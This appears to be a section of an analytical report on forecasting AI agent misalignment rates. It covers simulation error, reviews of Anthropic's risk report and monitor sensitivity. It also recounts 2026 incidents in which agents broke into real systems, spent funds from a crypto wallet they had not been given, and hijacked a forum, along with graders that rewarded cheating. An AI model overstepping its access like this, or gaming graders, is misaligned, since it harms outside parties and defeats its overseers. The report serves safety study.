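A chatbot's reply is one opportunity to fail, but an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a task. If each step has a one-in-100,000 chance of an unauthorised action, a run of 300 independent steps has about a one-in-330 chance of at least one. In practice the steps aren't independent, because an agent that has got past one restriction may have access it lacked before. A rate measured on early steps may therefore be too low for later ones, so counting failures per run is safer.

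Errors in a simulated environment build up in the same way. If each simulated tool response had a 0.5% chance of containing something unrealistic, 78% of runs with 300 calls would contain at least one such response.

Simulated tools can also fail less often than real ones. Williams and colleagues report that unexpected tool failures often induce misalignment, so an agent whose simulated tools always worked might look safer than it is. They gave their simulator the record of the original run partly so that it could reproduce such failures. The record is less useful when the new model acts substantially differently from the original run, which is presumably when a forecast matters most.

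When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding-agent tasks in simulation, its rates of misalignment were similar to those in employees' real use, which is encouraging. However, the sample included only tasks for which the researchers had the full state of the code, so it may have left out the tasks whose environments were hardest to reconstruct.

### Reviews of Anthropic's safety case

Developers combine evidence of this kind with other tests to argue that a model is safe enough to use. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February. Its argument rests largely on qualitative judgements, such as that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely".

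METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, has repeatedly questioned whether Anthropic's tests would detect a problem. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR judged the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to be low but warned that the evaluations could miss misaligned reasoning. METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March and disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was.

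In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published the third and most critical review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

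How much reassurance a clean assessment gives depends on its sensitivity, the share of dangerously misaligned models it would catch. Suppose someone thinks a model has a 5% chance of being dangerously misaligned, and an assessment then finds nothing. That probability falls to about 0.3% if the assessment would catch 95% of such models, but only to 2.6% if it would catch half. Nobody has a collection of dangerously misaligned frontier models on which to measure the true sensitivity. The argument from limited capabilities avoids this difficulty, but it weakens as models improve.

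Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions. The company has since announced greater access for independent evaluators, and the reviewers expect future work to be done on different terms.

### Whether tests foreshadowed the incidents of 2026

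In 2026, several AI agents interfered with outside computer systems while developers or evaluators were training or testing them. These incidents provide a rough check on whether earlier tests had given any warning, although they were not failures after public release.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The same commands would have harmed nobody in a properly sealed exercise. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a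 narrow task. It says that earlier system cards had described both faults. Tests before release had therefore shown these tendencies, but not how often they would lead to a real break-in.

Even after the fact, the measured rate depends on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, a rate of about 2 per 100,000. That search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth. A wider scan then covered roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds. Its first stage picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The scan found the same four cases and no others as serious, a rate of one in 120 million. Neither rate can be used to predict what would happen in another exercise with the same misconfiguration. All four cases came from evaluations built by one partner, so they are closer to a single failure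 than to four independent ones. Finding all four known cases is also limited evidence of the scan's sensitivity, since a scan with only a 50% chance of catching each case would still find all four about 6% of the time.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, recorded a much higher rate in its own hacking exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. At that rate, ten runs would have a 90% chance of revealing the behaviour at least once. But a forecast based on ordinary conversations would have missed it, because it occurred in an unusual setting, a hacking task with live internet access and the model's cyber safeguards switched off.

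There is less evidence that OpenAI foresaw its incidents. By mid-October, the company had published 19, most of them from May or June, and it had typically discovered or disclosed them months later. In one incident on 26 June, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and used the funds to make a payment. OpenAI discovered this in September. GPT-5.6 Sol did overstep more often than GPT-5.5 in simulated tasks, but anticipating this act would have required a much more specific test.

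In the best-known case, an agent hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. The hack caught officials by surprise, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). Forlini cites the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's suggestion that automated graders had rewarded cheating in earlier training. If so, the graders' failure to detect cheating both encouraged it and kept it out of the results that might have given warning.

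Calculating a failure rate from the 19 incidents requires knowing how many runs they came from. The list may also be incomplete. *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (MacDonald, 2026) reports that Reuters had revealed an undisclosed case in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki forum.

Both developers have responded with changes. OpenAI says it has blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, improved its grading and extended its monitoring to all such traffic. Anthropic at first told Congress that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company later retreated from this explanation, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that it could have handled the matter better. Fixing a misconfiguration lowers *c*, the share of runs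 in which the dangerous condition occurs, but leaves *r*, the model's tendency to misbehave under it, unchanged. Cutting off the internet makes testing safer, but it also means that tests no longer cover how models behave with live internet access.

### When an overestimate is the safer error

Suppose that releasing a model with a serious flaw would be 100 times as bad as delaying its release. Delay is then the better choice whenever the probability of the flaw exceeds 1%. When harm would be severe and hard to reverse, overestimating the risk is usually safer than underestimating it, which is why some scoring rules penalise underestimates more heavily.

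Delaying a release may do more harm than a minor fault that the developer could correct within days. False alarms also take up investigators' time and can lead developers to make models refuse harmless requests. An overestimate can also make a dangerous release look safe. If the forecast is ten times too high for the old model but accurate for its successor, the successor will look safer even if it fails five times as often.

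Developers can report an upper limit beside the estimate and use that limit for decisions about severe harm, instead of building caution into the estimate itself. If a judge flags none of 200,000 simulated replies, the formula that Williams and colleagues use gives an estimate of 0.25 per 100,000, while the 95% upper limit is 1.5 per 100,000. At 2.5 billion messages a day, that upper limit is equivalent to 37,500 failures a day, and would be higher if the judge misses some.
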